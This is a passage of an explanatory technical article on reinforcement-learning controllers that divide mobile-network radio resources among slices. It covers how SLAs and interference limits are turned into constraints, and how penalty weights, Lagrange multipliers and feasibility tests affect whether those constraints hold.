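# Learned resource allocation in mobile networks: keeping service-level agreements and interference limits as hard constraints

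## How mobile networks share out radio resources, and where learning comes in

Learned resource allocation uses trained models to decide how a mobile network divides its radio spectrum and transmit power among the people and machines connected to it. Engineers have traditionally made these decisions with written rules or by solving optimisation problems. Researchers, and more recently operators, have begun to hand some of them to models that learn from network measurements. The operator must still provide what its contracts require for some customers and keep the interference it causes to others within the limits set by licences and sharing rules.

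### Blocks, power and interference

A mobile network reaches its users through base stations, radio sites that each cover one or more areas called cells. The base stations and their software make up the radio access network (RAN). Each base station divides its spectrum by frequency and time, and the smallest unit it allocates is the resource block, which is twelve adjacent narrow frequency channels for one time slot. In a common 5G configuration, each channel is 30 kHz wide and a slot lasts half a millisecond. A block then covers 360 kHz, and a 100 MHz carrier has 273 of them in every slot.

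How much data a block carries depends on the SINR, the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio. It is the power that a receiver gets from its own base station, divided by the power it gets from everyone else on the same frequency plus background noise:

SINR = S / (I + N)

The highest data rate that the block can support is its bandwidth times log₂(1 + SINR). Real links stay somewhat below that ceiling.

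For example, two neighbouring cells, A and B, might transmit on the same block, each to one user. Each user receives 10 units of signal power, 1 unit of interference from the other cell and 1 unit of noise, which gives an SINR of 5 and a rate of about 0.93 Mbit/s. If A doubles its power, its user's SINR rises to 10 and its rate to 1.25 Mbit/s. B's user receives twice the interference, so its SINR drops to 3.3 and its rate to 0.76 Mbit/s. The total rate rises from 1.86 to 2.01 Mbit/s even though B's user is worse off. If B then doubles its power too, both users get 1.06 Mbit/s, 14 per cent more than at the start for twice the power. The same arithmetic applies when the affected receiver belongs to a different system, such as a naval radar in a shared band.

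### Slices and service-level agreements

Users of one cell can need very different things. A slice is a logically separate part of a network that the operator reserves for one service or customer, with its own performance targets. Suppose a port rents a slice so that office staff can steer cranes remotely. The commands are small, but a late command is useless and possibly dangerous, so the port and the operator agree that 99.9 per cent of packets must cross the radio link within 10 milliseconds. The same base station serves ordinary broadband users, including passengers watching video at the ferry terminal. A delay of 200 milliseconds hardly matters to them, because the player buffers several seconds ahead.

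The service-level agreement (SLA) is the contract that sets the port's target and the consequences if the operator misses it. To meet the target, the operator sets aside blocks for the cranes, but these stand idle most of the time. Lending them to broadband users lets the cell carry more traffic, but if the operator lends too many, the next burst of crane commands has to queue.

### Who decides, and how fast

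Software in the base station called the scheduler assigns blocks to users in every slot, about once a millisecond or faster. For slower decisions made above the scheduler, O-RAN, a set of open specifications for radio networks, provides a platform called the RAN intelligent controller (RIC), which can run control applications from different suppliers. Verizon explains in presenting its own RIC that automation software used to come from the same vendors as the proprietary equipment, in a closed ecosystem.

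The applications come in two types, xApps and rApps, which differ mainly in speed. The table below lists the ranges for both, from *AI-Native Open RAN* (Barker, Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues, 2026).

| Who or what decides | How often | Typical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler in the base station | about every millisecond | which user gets which block, and how much data to put in it |
| xApp | about every 10 milliseconds to 1 second | each slice's share of the blocks, power, interference between cells |
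| rApp | every few seconds to hours | demand forecasts, policies for the xApps, management of the models |
| Human planners | weeks to years | sites, antennas, spectrum, which SLAs to offer |

Each layer sets rules for the one below it, and measurements pass back up. An rApp might send down a policy that favours the crane slice during unloading hours. An xApp turns that policy into a quota, say 30 of the 273 blocks, and the scheduler picks individual packets within the quota.

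An application's speed affects what it can promise. If an xApp acts every 100 milliseconds, ten of the port's 10-millisecond deadlines pass between decisions. It cannot respond to a burst of commands that starts and ends in that interval, so it has to reserve enough capacity beforehand. Barker and colleagues point out that measuring, computing and signalling also take time, and the network may have changed by the time an action takes effect. The trip to a central RIC takes too long for decisions faster than 10 milliseconds, so researchers have proposed dApps, applications that run beside the base station's own functions.

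### Why operators want learning

An operator setting the crane slice's quota would like a formula that converts a number of blocks into a latency. Queueing theory supplies one for an idealised case. If packets arrive independently at random at a rate λ, and transmission times are exponentially distributed with an average rate μ, the average delay is 1/(μ − λ). A slice that can send 1,000 packets a second and receives 800 has an average delay of 5 milliseconds, which rises to 10 if it receives 900. In this model, the delay that 99.9 per cent of packets stay under is about 6.9 times the average. Even at 800 packets a second, that is about 35 milliseconds, far above the port's target.

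A real slice satisfies none of these assumptions. Crane commands arrive in bursts. The amount a block can carry changes with the SINR, sometimes from one slot to the next, and the base station must resend lost packets. The result also depends on the scheduler's rules and on what the neighbouring cells are doing. No exact formula covers all this. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) consider learning well suited to the RAN partly because it does not need a complete analytical model of channels, traffic and movement.

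The other reason is that it is hard to compute a good answer in time. A single cell can divide 273 blocks among five slices in about 240 million ways, even before it sets power levels. When cells interfere with one another, choosing the powers is also a non-convex problem, so a search can settle on a solution that beats its near neighbours but is still far from the best. Good approximate methods exist, but they must run again each time conditions change. With a trained model, most of the computation happens during training, and each decision then takes one pass through the model.

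According to Lu and colleagues, conventional optimisation and hand-written rules still work well under well-defined operating conditions, but are difficult to design and maintain when traffic, objectives and limits keep shifting.

### How reinforcement learning produces a controller

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on a numerical reward. For an xApp that divides blocks between the port and the broadband users, the state consists of the queue lengths, signal quality and current quotas that the controller can observe. The action is a new division of the blocks, and the reward is a number that scores the result, such as total throughput in the next interval. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. It is now usually a neural network, and once trained it is the controller.

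Training goes round a loop. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action in the current state, and the program draws one and applies it. The network responds, and the program records the reward and the new state. An update then adjusts the neural network so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more probable, and disappointing ones less so. The quantity that the updates push up is normally a discounted sum of future rewards,

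r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number slightly below 1. The discounting lets the training take account of delayed effects, such as a queue that starts to build now and causes trouble later. With γ = 0.99 and a decision every 100 milliseconds, a reward ten seconds ahead still counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one.

The loop cannot learn about actions that nobody has tried. Suppose every quota so far has given the cranes at least 30 blocks, and this has always been enough. If 20 would also be enough, the broadband users could have ten more blocks in every slot from then on. The data don't show whether it would, so the way to find out is to try 20 and observe the result. This is exploration, and the method depends on it. On a live network, the port bears the consequences if 20 turns out to be too few.

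For this reason, much of the training takes place in simulators, on testbeds and in digital twins, which are software copies of a particular network. Barker and colleagues describe these as a way to vary traffic, movement and interference without unsafe exploration on production equipment. They also warn that a controller may perform worse when traffic, radio conditions or network layout differ from those in its training. Lu and colleagues add that practical controllers must work with delayed, aggregated measurements and changing numbers of users and cells. Learned controllers are least reliable under changing conditions, which are also the best argument for using them instead of fixed rules.

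### What runs in live networks in 2026

Operators use "AI" for two different things. Some models help a base station with one narrow task while the conventional scheduler still allocates the resource blocks. A controller that reallocates resources on its own is a bigger step, and unlike those models, it puts SLAs and interference limits at risk.

Most of the figures operators have announced are for the assisting kind, above all for link adaptation, the choice of how much data to pack into a transmission given the current signal. In March, Ericsson (2026) reported a trial with the Australian operator Optus in which reinforcement learning made that choice. The companies say throughput in the cell rose by more than 20 per cent in medium to poor radio conditions. The trial covered a single site, with a wider rollout due over the second half of the year. *AI-RAN gets real* (Blackman, 2026) reports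 that by September Optus was also claiming gains in coverage prediction from its live network, though the South Korean operator SK Telecom cautioned that such features remain hard to extend across equipment from several vendors. AT&T (2026) reports a gain of up to 20 per cent over rule-based link adaptation in a proof of concept. T-Mobile is testing at larger scale, with large commercial trials on live traffic of a scheduler with link adaptation, in which a neural network predicts radio conditions. Ericsson (2026) puts the gains at up to 15 per cent.

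A mistake in link adaptation wastes capacity or delays a packet by forcing a retransmission, but it does not cause one slice's resource blocks to go to another.

The rApps have a wider reach. AT&T put one from an independent supplier into its live network in July 2025, where it adjusts the RAN according to measurements and policy goals, as RCR Wireless News reports in *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025). Verizon is beginning a national rollout of Ericsson's rApp platform, with the first deployments due before the end of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Verizon commences roll-out of AI RAN optimisations through Ericsson Intelligent Controller*. One of the platform's applications changes an antenna's coverage area to move traffic between neighbouring cells. The two companies credit it with increasing downlink throughput by up to 8.9 per cent and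 uplink throughput by up to 8 per cent. However, they have not disclosed where or for how long they tested, or against what baseline, according to IEEE Techblog's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout*. Verizon intends to move from scripted automation to AI that acts across the network, while keeping control of the guardrails itself, as Blackman (2026) reports in *Where the agentic world kicks in*.

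A scheduler at SK Telecom comes closest to a controller that reallocates resources on its own. In RCR Wireless News' *SK Telecom advances AI-native networks with Ericsson* (2026), SK Telecom's Yu Takki describes a reinforcement learning scheduler that redistributes frequency, time and spatial resources in real time to reduce interference between cells, as part of the gains the company expects from AI in the RAN. Barker and colleagues' examples of learned slice control are mostly experimental. One, REAL, runs a reinforcement learning xApp on an open-source RIC with open-source base station software. Another, DORA, keeps learning online while it divides resources among several slices.

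AI in the RAN is still used on a modest scale, with about 15 Ericsson customers running live deployments or trials as of September, according to Tomás (2026), *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale*.

Training on average efficiency pushes a controller towards whatever raises the average, even if that means missing the port's deadline or, as with cells A and B, degrading a neighbour's signal. Such a reward doesn't keep the controller within an SLA or an interference limit, so the operator has to build in those limits another way.

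## How a promise or a limit becomes a constraint

A controller can respect a limit only if someone has written it as an inequality between a number and a quantity that the network can measure or compute. Contracts and interference rules are rarely written that way, and how engineers translate them affects what the customer gets.

### From contract text to an inequality

Engineers call the technical part of an SLA its service-level specification. *Service Level Specifications*, guidance from the industrial 5G association 5G-ACIA, lists what a factory might include in one, such as latency, data rate, availability and survival time, which is how long a machine can keep working without a fresh message. Operators describe slices with a similar list, the *Generic Network Slice Template* from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association.

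Even when filled in, the template leaves much unspecified. Availability is the time during which the service meets the agreed quality, divided by the time during which the system should deliver it, but GSMA does not specify whether to calculate this over an hour or a year. Guaranteed throughput is the total for all the slice's users. It reflects the resources the operator has set aside, and the customer should not expect it to hold wherever the users are, because the same resource blocks carry less data at the edge of a cell.

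The port's promise from the previous section, that 99.9 per cent of packets cross the radio link within 10 milliseconds, becomes

(packets later than 10 ms) / (all packets) ≤ 0.001

Someone still has to decide which packets to count, and over what period.

A promised data rate becomes a limit on transmit powers. Li, Han and Yang (2020), in *Multicell Power Control under Rate Constraints with Deep Learning*, work through the steps for neighbouring cells on the same frequency. Suppose user i needs r bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. The rate is log₂(1 + SINR), so the user needs an SINR of at least β = 2ʳ − 1. On a 360 kHz block, for example, a promise of 0.57 Mbit/s means r = 1.585 and β = 2. Multiplying out the fraction in the SINR gives

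gᵢᵢpᵢ ≥ βᵢ(Σ gᵢⱼpⱼ + σ²)

where pⱼ is the power of base station j, gᵢⱼ is the gain (the fraction of that power which reaches user i), σ² is the noise, and the sum runs over all the other base stations. The powers enter only as multiples and sums, which makes the condition easy to check once the gains are known.

An interference rule puts a ceiling on what arrives at somebody else's receiver, such as a naval radar:

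g₁p₁ + g₂p₂ + … ≤ I_max

Suppose two base stations reach the receiver with gains of 0.1 and 0.02, and the interference limit is 0.03. If both transmit at a power of 0.25, they reach the limit exactly. The nearer station can then raise its power by 0.01 only if the other cuts its power by 0.05. Checking the limit therefore requires knowing the power of both stations.

### Every step, or over a period

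Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *CLARA*, a reinforcement learning system that shares bandwidth among slices, separate limits by when they must hold. An instantaneous constraint applies at every decision step t:

C(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ε for every t

where sₜ is the state of the network, aₜ the allocation and C a cost such as latency. A cumulative constraint limits a total or an average over time. In CLARA it takes the same discounted form as the reward:

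E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ ω

where Cₜ is the cost at step t and E is the average over all the ways the future might turn out.

In their simulation, a base station divides 100 Mbit/s among video, voice and low-latency data once a second. Two constraints are instantaneous. The allocations must add up to no more than 100 Mbit/s every second, and each slice's average latency must stay under its limit. The cumulative constraint limits dissatisfaction, their term for the share of a slice's demand that goes unserved. A slice that needs 10 Mbit/s and gets 8 adds 0.2 to its running total for that second. It can receive less than it needs in some seconds, as long as the running total stays below ω.

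An operator can put both a cumulative and an instantaneous limit on the same quantity. Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025) do this in *SafeSlice* for the latency of a virtual reality slice, and note that most of the earlier work they reviewed does not distinguish between the two. If latency alternates between 2 and 16 milliseconds, its average of 9 satisfies a cumulative limit of 10 milliseconds, but every other step breaks an instantaneous limit of 10.

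The cumulative constraint in training also differs slightly from the one in the contract. With γ = 0.99 and a decision every 100 milliseconds, the first minute carries more than 99 per cent of the weight, whereas an SLA may count violations over a month. Liu and colleagues allow a cost to have its own discount factor, and moving it closer to 1 narrows the gap. The expectation is harder to reconcile with the contract because it averages over many possible runs, so a policy can satisfy the constraint on average and still violate the SLA in the run that actually occurs.

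### What the controller can check in advance

Some limits depend only on the action. The block total is one, and the power cap is another:

b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ 273 and 0 ≤ p ≤ P_max

Liu and colleagues call such constraints explicit because a program can compute them exactly before any transmission. In one power-control design that Lu and colleagues describe, the controller can only choose powers between 10 and 40 dBm (10 milliwatts to 10 watts), whatever the neural network has learned.

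An implicit constraint looks just as simple on paper:

latency(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 10 ms

No exact formula gives the latency of a real slice, so the controller has to predict it. Nagib and colleagues train a separate model to predict latency and use it to replace allocations that look unsafe. Liu and colleagues class interference as an implicit constraint too. The sum of channel gains times transmit powers is easy to compute, but the gains are estimates, and a network may have no measurement of the path to a receiver it does not serve.

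### What "hard" can mean

A hard constraint is a limit that must hold even if performance suffers. Engineers can enforce a power cap or a limit on total resource blocks in every slot, with any controller, but they cannot guarantee limits on latency, data rate or received interference. For example, a controller serving port cranes may give them every block in the cell and still miss the deadline because a ship has moved between a crane and the antenna.

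The strongest promise available for these quantities is a probabilistic constraint:

Pr(latency ≤ 10 ms) ≥ 1 − α

Setting α = 0.001 gives the port's 99.9 per cent. The promise means little unless the parties also agree on a time window and the conditions under which it applies.

Nikolaidis, Zoulkarni and Baras, in *Bandwidth Provisioning for Network Slices with Per User QoS Guarantees*, build an SLA in this way. From queueing theory they calculate W*, the bandwidth needed to keep every connected user's average delay within that user's limit. It changes as people come and go. The operator sets aside a fixed amount, W_r, chosen so that

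Pr(W* ≤ W_r) ≥ 0.9

In a 90-hour simulation of a slice with 50 registered users, 400 resource blocks were enough 93.41 per cent of the time, and the slice needed more for the other six hours or so.

Even the 0.9 is uncertain, because the operator has to estimate how W* varies by drawing random cases. With about 69,000 cases, there is at most a 10 per cent chance that the estimated probabilities are off by more than 5 points. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore aim for 95 per cent in the estimate, which gives them 90 per cent confidence that the slice has enough bandwidth at least 90 per cent of the time. The calculation assumes that users behave as they did when the operator gathered its statistics, so it no longer applies if, for example, the port doubles its number of cranes.

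Mobile standards also attach conditions to their delay limits. 3GPP, the body that writes the standards, gives each class of traffic a delay budget, for example 100 milliseconds for a voice call. For ordinary traffic with a guaranteed bit rate, 98 per cent of packets must arrive within the budget if the sender does not exceed that rate. 3GPP describes the budget as a "soft upper bound", since a late packet need not count as lost. In a stricter, delay-critical class, a late packet does count as lost if the sender keeps to its rate and a maximum burst size. In both cases, 3GPP notes that exceptions such as brief link outages can always occur.

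The budget runs from the device to the far side of the operator's core network, so engineers subtract the core's share to find what is left for the radio link. If the core takes 20 of the 100 milliseconds, the radio constraint is 80 milliseconds.

### What 99.9 per cent allows

Suppose the port's contract counts time instead of packets: in 99.9 per cent of one-second windows, the crane link must work properly. A day has 86,400 seconds, so about 86 of them may be bad. The allowance grows with the period over which the contract calculates the percentage:

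| Period | Bad time allowed at 99.9 per cent |
|---|---|
| One hour | 3.6 seconds |
| One day | 86 seconds |
| 30 days | 43 minutes |
| One year | 8 hours 46 minutes |

The percentage doesn't require the bad seconds to be spread out. If they occurred independently, three in a row would happen about once in 32 years. In practice they cluster, because a ship can block the signal for a minute or a crowd can fill the cell for an hour. All 86 bad seconds allowed in a day can fall in a single emergency without the operator breaking its promise.

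A learned controller can make this worse. Lending the cranes' resource blocks to broadband users earns the most reward when the cell is busiest. If the controller is allowed some bad seconds, training therefore favors using them up at busy times, including during an accident at the terminal, when everyone uses their phone at once.

Averaging also hides gaps in service when the promise is a data rate. 3GPP defines a guaranteed bit rate over an averaging window, by default two seconds for voice and video calls. A flow guaranteed 10 Mbit/s can receive nothing for one second and 20 Mbit/s in the next without violating the guarantee. This would not harm a download, but an operator steering a crane by camera would see the picture freeze.

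Availability also depends on which hours the contract counts. If the cranes work eight hours a day and the contract counts idle seconds as good, all 86 bad seconds can fall within the working day, and the link then works for 99.7 per cent of the time that matters to the port. GSMA's definition divides by the time the system should deliver the service, which avoids this problem only if the contract specifies those hours.

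For this reason, availability needs other figures beside it. *Joint Analysis of Channel Availability and Time Based Reliability Metrics* recommends reading it together with mean up time, mean down time and mean time between failures. An outage of a tenth of a second every 100 seconds gives 99.9 per cent availability, and so does one outage of 86 seconds a day. The rail network requirements in iTecSpec's *Performance requirements for rail-bound mass transit* are closer to how outages affect a machine. They count a service as unavailable when an expected message fails to arrive within a set time, which is at least the maximum latency plus the survival time. If the cranes can keep working for 90 milliseconds without a command, a single late packet does no harm, but a gap of more than 100 milliseconds is an outage. The port could then ask for a limit on the length of any outage as well as on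 the daily total. Meeting that limit would still depend on the radio channel, so the limit would need its own probability.

### Whose latency?

A slice can meet its target on average while one of its users does not. If 19 cranes have a latency of 5 milliseconds and the twentieth has 100, the average is 9.75 milliseconds, which is within a 10-millisecond limit even though the twentieth crane is unusable.

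Nikolaidis and colleagues tested a slice with ten video callers and one online gamer. The gamer needed an average delay of at most 30 milliseconds, so they gave the slice enough bandwidth to keep the average delay over all users below 30 milliseconds. The gamer's own delay still exceeded the limit, and by more as the gamer's signal weakened. The same happened when all the users ran the same application and one had a weaker signal.

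Much of the learning research measures an average over users. SafeSlice's safety check predicts the mean latency of a slice's users, and CLARA's latency limit applies to the mean for each type of user. Such a controller can satisfy its constraint at every step even if the same user's latency exceeds the limit every time.

Per-user limits require more bandwidth, since the slice needs enough for its most demanding user, who may just be in the worst location. This helps explain why GSMA's throughput guarantee applies to the whole slice without covering every user location. An operator that sells per-user guarantees has to restrict where they apply or set aside capacity that will often be idle.

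### Promises that cannot all be kept

So far, each constraint has stood alone. Several together may have no solution, and interference gives the clearest example.

Take two links on the same block, each with a direct gain of 1, a cross gain of 0.2 and noise of 0.1. Both customers have a promise that works out to an SINR of 2. Each link then needs a power of at least twice the interference plus noise:

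p₁ ≥ 2(0.2p₂ + 0.1) and p₂ ≥ 2(0.2p₁ + 0.1)

Without interference, each link would need a power of 0.2. When both transmit at 0.2, each has to add 0.08 to overcome the other's interference. That creates more interference, so each adds another 0.032, and so on. Each increase is 0.4 times the previous one, so each link's power settles at 0.2 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.333. If the equipment or the licence caps power at 0.3, the two promises cannot both be kept, and with both links at the cap, each reaches an SINR of only 1.875.

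With a target of 5, each link starts at a power of 0.5 and adds 0.5 every round without end. Raising the power of both transmitters brings the SINR closer to 5 but never reaches it, because each link's interference is always a fifth of its signal.

The same reasoning works for any number of links. *A Distributed Power Control and Transmission Rate Allocation Algorithm over Multiple Channels* (2011) gives the general form, which collects the inequalities into one:

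p ≥ Cp + η

Here Cᵢⱼ = βᵢgᵢⱼ/gᵢᵢ for two different links and zero on the diagonal, and ηᵢ = βᵢσ²/gᵢᵢ is the power that link i would need if it were alone. The test has two steps:

1. Find the spectral radius of C, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It is the long-run factor by which each round of power increases grows or shrinks. If it is 1 or more, no powers meet the targets.
2. If it is below 1, compute the minimum powers p* = (I − C)⁻¹η and compare them with the caps. Li and colleagues note that any powers which meet all the targets are at least as high as these on every link. If one entry of p* exceeds its cap, the promises are therefore incompatible.

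In the example, the spectral radius is 0.2 times the target, so it is 0.4 for a target of 2 and exactly 1 for a target of 5.

Operators can also use the feasibility test to find out how much they can promise. *Achieving Global Optimality for Weighted Sum-Rate Maximization* (Liu, Zhang and Chua, 2012) fixes the proportions in which users share the total rate, then repeats the test to find the highest total the network can support. With equal shares and a cap of 0.3, the two links can each have an SINR of 1.875, or about 0.55 Mbit/s per block, slightly less than the promised 0.57.

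More spectrum would solve this problem. If each link had its own block, it would reach an SINR of 3 at a power of 0.3, enough for 0.72 Mbit/s. But the operator would be using two blocks instead of the planned one, and a busy cell may not have a spare block.

The answer also depends on how accurate the gains used in the test are, and gains change as people move. If the cross gain rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the minimum power for a target of 2 rises from 0.333 to 0.5. Promises that were compatible may therefore become incompatible later in the day.

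### Who gets in, and who loses first

Each new customer makes the test harder to pass. If a third link joins, with the same gains and the same target of 2, the minimum power on every link rises from 0.333 to 1. With a fourth, the spectral radius is 1.2, and no controller, learned or otherwise, can meet all four targets at any power. The operator therefore has to refuse the fourth link or offer it a lower target before it starts transmitting. *Power Control in Two-Tier Femtocell Networks* (2008) applies the same condition to a large cell with small indoor base stations inside its area, where each new indoor station adds to the interference that the others have to overcome.

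Admission control means refusing new users or traffic to protect existing promises, and 5G has several forms of it. For each slice, a 3GPP network function can cap the number of registered devices and data sessions, and operators may exempt emergency and priority services. These caps don't account for the fact that a device at the edge of a cell needs far more blocks than one beside the mast. The network can also check individual flows of traffic. Each flow has a priority level from 1 (highest) to 15, which helps the network decide whether to accept it when resources are short. Two other settings determine whether a flow may take resources from one with lower priority and whether it can lose its own. A port, for example, would want its crane commands to be able to displace other flows without being displaced themselves.

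Admission control cannot prevent every conflict, because channels worsen and demand surges after flows have been admitted. The network then needs a rule for which promises to break first. In the two-link example with a cap of 0.3, suppose the first link has priority and keeps its SINR of 2. The second must then limit its power to 0.25, which gives it an SINR of 1.56 and a rate of 0.49 Mbit/s. 3GPP has a separate scheduling priority for this situation. During congestion, the flows with the lowest priority numbers have their requirements met first. If a base station cannot meet a flow's guarantee, it can report that the rate "can no longer be guaranteed", and it normally keeps the flow running below the promised level. With that warning, the port could slow its cranes before commands are lost.

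Learned controllers need this kind of order just as much. Li and colleagues design their controller assuming that the promised rates are achievable. SafeSlice's safety layer picks the nearest allocation among those it predicts to be safe, so it requires at least one such allocation. When none exists, the outcome depends on whatever else the designers have specified, or on the reward.

In one of CLARA's tests, demand from the low-latency slice averaged about 295 Mbit/s on a base station with a capacity of 100 Mbit/s. A simple rule that divided bandwidth in proportion to demand gave that slice nearly everything. Its users still got too little and left, and so did the video and voice users. CLARA gave more to video and voice and kept more users on the network, which is sensible for total throughput. However, CLARA learned that priority in training, and no operator had chosen it. If the low-latency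 slice had served the port's cranes, they could have lost bandwidth to video. Before anyone can call a controller safe, the operator has to decide whom to admit and which agreements to break first, and the controller has to follow that order when no allocation satisfies everyone.

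## Training a controller to respect constraints

Training usually accounts for the operator's inequalities by treating the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The controller maximises the discounted sum of rewards, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, while keeping its expected cumulative costs within set limits. Liu and colleagues formulate CLARA's slicing problem this way, with throughput as the reward and dissatisfaction as the cost. Other designs replace the discounted sums with long-run averages. If the cost is 1 in every step that breaks the SLA and 0 otherwise, its average is the violation rate.

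Suppose the port's slice can have either 20 or 30 blocks. With 30, the SLA fails in 0.1 per cent of steps, and with 20 it fails in 1.5 per cent. The limit is 1 per cent, and the operator wants to use as few blocks as possible. Always giving the slice 30 blocks respects the limit, but the optimum is to give it 20 blocks in 64 per cent of steps and 30 in the rest. That takes 23.6 blocks on average and breaks the SLA in 1 per cent of steps. In this formulation, the best controller breaks the SLA as often as the limit allows.

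### A fixed penalty

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so the simplest approach is to fold the cost into the reward:

reward = −(blocks used) − w × (SLA violations)

The weight w sets how many blocks a violation counts as. In the example, going from 20 to 30 blocks prevents 0.014 violations per step, so the extra 10 blocks are justified only if w is above 10/0.014, or about 714. No value of w makes the controller target the 1 per cent limit. With a weight of 100, it learns to allocate 20 blocks and breaks the limit, and with a weight of 1,000 it learns to allocate 30, which is more protection than the contract requires.

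A weight that works today can also fail later. Suppose a new row of containers weakens the signal, so that allocating 30 blocks now fails in 1.2 per cent of steps and the cranes need 45 to get back to 0.1 per cent. At a weight of 1,000, the move to 45 avoids a penalty equal to 11 blocks but uses 15 more. A controller trained under these conditions therefore stays at 30 and breaks the limit. The engineers chose the weight without knowing how many violations the controller would accept to save blocks.

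In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning With Kernels for Resource Allocation in RAN Slices*, Alcaraz, Losilla and colleagues (2022) make the same objection to earlier slicing research. They argue that a weighted sum cannot hold violations below a chosen level, and that engineers have to tune the weights by trial and error, which is hard on a network in service. They tried weights of 100 and 1,000 with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The larger weight prevented more violations during learning, but the ranking of the algorithms still changed from one simulated scenario to the next.

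Their own method, KBRL, has no such weight. For each slice, a classifier predicts whether a given number of blocks will meet the SLA under current conditions. The controller takes the smallest number predicted to be enough and adds a safety margin. It tracks how often the prediction proves wrong at each margin and uses the smallest margin whose estimated error rate is within the operator's limit. The classifier learns quickly because each outcome supplies many training examples. If 25 blocks were enough, any larger number would have been enough too, and if 25 were too few, so was any smaller number.

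Alcaraz and colleagues designed KBRL to learn from scratch on an operating network, but they tested it only in simulation. In the main scenarios, five slices shared one cell and the controller made a decision every 50 milliseconds. Each of the 30 runs per scenario had 40,000 learning steps, about 33 minutes of network time. KBRL broke far fewer SLAs than any of the standard algorithms, and after the learning phase it also used fewer blocks than most of them. In a smaller scenario with two slices, however, an oracle that simulated the outcome of every allocation in advance met every SLA with roughly half the blocks KBRL used.

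KBRL also fails to prioritize slices when the cell is full. If the slices together need more blocks than the cell has, the controller cuts the cranes' allocation by the same proportion as the video viewers'. This happened in fewer than one decision in ten, but priority matters most in those decisions.

### A learned price on violations

Instead of guessing the weight, the training program can adjust it as it goes. The adjustable weight is a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and it works as a price on violations. After each round of training, the program measures the violation rate v and updates the price:

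λ ← max(0, λ + α(v − limit))

Here α is a step size. The penalty weight rises when violations exceed the limit and falls when they are below it, but never becomes negative. The policy then trains for another round with the new weight.

The table follows the crane example with a limit of 1 per cent, a starting penalty weight of 650 and a step size of 10,000. A round at 1.5 per cent raises the penalty weight by 50, and a round at 0.1 per cent lowers it by 90.

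| Round | Price | Blocks | Violations | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 | 20 | 1.5% | 700 |
| 2 | 700 | 20 | 1.5% | 750 |
| 3 | 750 | 30 | 0.1% | 660 |
| 4 | 660 | 20 | 1.5% | 710 |
| 5 | 710 | 20 | 1.5% | 760 |
| 6 | 760 | 30 | 0.1% | 670 |

The Lagrange multiplier hovers around 714 and never settles, because the controller takes 20 blocks when the multiplier is below that value and 30 when it is above. Over many rounds, the controller takes 20 blocks 64 per cent of the time and violations average 1 per cent, which matches the optimum. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 714, but the controller still switches between 20 and 30 blocks.

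A real policy can choose many quotas between 20 and 30 and changes gradually, so its swings are less abrupt. It also responds late to changes in the penalty on violations. The penalty keeps rising until violations fall to the limit, and by then it is too high. Violations then keep falling, and the slice holds more blocks than it needs until the penalty has dropped far enough for the cycle to start again.

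The swings matter because the operator deploys the policy from one round, not the average of all the rounds. Stopping training after round 3 gives the cranes a controller that fails in 0.1 per cent of steps, while stopping after round 5 gives them one that fails in 1.5 per cent.

Even a policy that meets the limit exactly does so only on average. A month without violations followed by a month with 2 per cent violations satisfies a 1 per cent limit. Liu and colleagues train CLARA with a related technique, interior-point policy optimisation, in which the penalty grows steeply as the expected cost approaches its limit. This discourages the policy from operating close to the limit, but the limit still applies only to the average.

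*Flexible RAN Slicing in Open RAN with Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zangooei, Golkarifard and colleagues, 2023) applies a learned penalty for constraint violations to cells with many slices. In its controller, CMARS, each slice has its own agent, which allocates only that slice's resource blocks. The agents act one after another in random order, each choosing from the blocks that remain. Slices of the same type share one neural network, so a new slice can start with a trained policy. CMARS aims to use as few blocks as possible while keeping each slice's expected violations under a threshold.

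Zangooei and colleagues tested CMARS on an extended version of Alcaraz and colleagues' simulator. With 12 to 18 slices in a cell, it broke about half as many SLAs as the state of the art and used 9 per cent more blocks. To see what the learned penalty weight contributes, they also built MARS, a similar multi-agent controller with a fixed penalty of 1,000 per violation. In scenarios with low-latency slices, MARS used about 17 per cent fewer blocks than CMARS but had 43 per cent more violations. When slices joined and left during the test, MARS reserved more blocks than it needed, so the same penalty was too weak in one setting and too strong in the other. MARS and CMARS also differ in their reward and training algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning the penalty weight.

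The published settings also raise doubt about how much adjusting the Lagrange multiplier affected training. They list a Lagrangian coefficient of 10 and a step size of one ten-millionth. At that step size, an excess of 1 at every update would take ten million updates to raise the multiplier by 1. If 10 is the starting value, the multiplier barely moved, and CMARS trained with a nearly fixed penalty.

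The limit used in training also differs considerably from a service-level agreement. With a discount factor of 0.4 and a decision every 50 milliseconds, the first three decisions, or 150 milliseconds, carry 94 per cent of the weight. Each agent's cost combines violations in its own slice with those in other slices, so a low cost does not show that any particular slice is within its own threshold.

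KBRL did worse in these tests than in its own. It broke about six times as many SLAs as CMARS when blocks were scarce, and came close to CMARS when they were plentiful. Zangooei and colleagues suspect that KBRL did worse because it plans only one step ahead. Both sets of results come from versions of the same simulator, and a change of load was enough to turn KBRL from a method with almost no violations into one of the weaker ones.

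CMARS breaks SLAs early in training, before its policy improves. Its designers therefore expect operators to train it in a simulator, a digital twin or a pilot testbed before deployment. The designers had not yet run it on a testbed.

### Training on the tail

Much slicing research trains on average delay, which can be low even when many packets arrive late. Tehrani and Alsoliman (2025), in *Percentile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning and Reward Based Personalization*, instead train a controller to use as few blocks as it can while keeping the probability of a late packet below a limit, for example 10 per cent with a deadline of 5 milliseconds. The reward subtracts the blocks used and adds a score for each packet. With the 10 per cent limit, an on-time packet scores 0.1λ and a late one scores −0.9λ, so the scores add up to zero when exactly 90 per cent of packets arrive on time.

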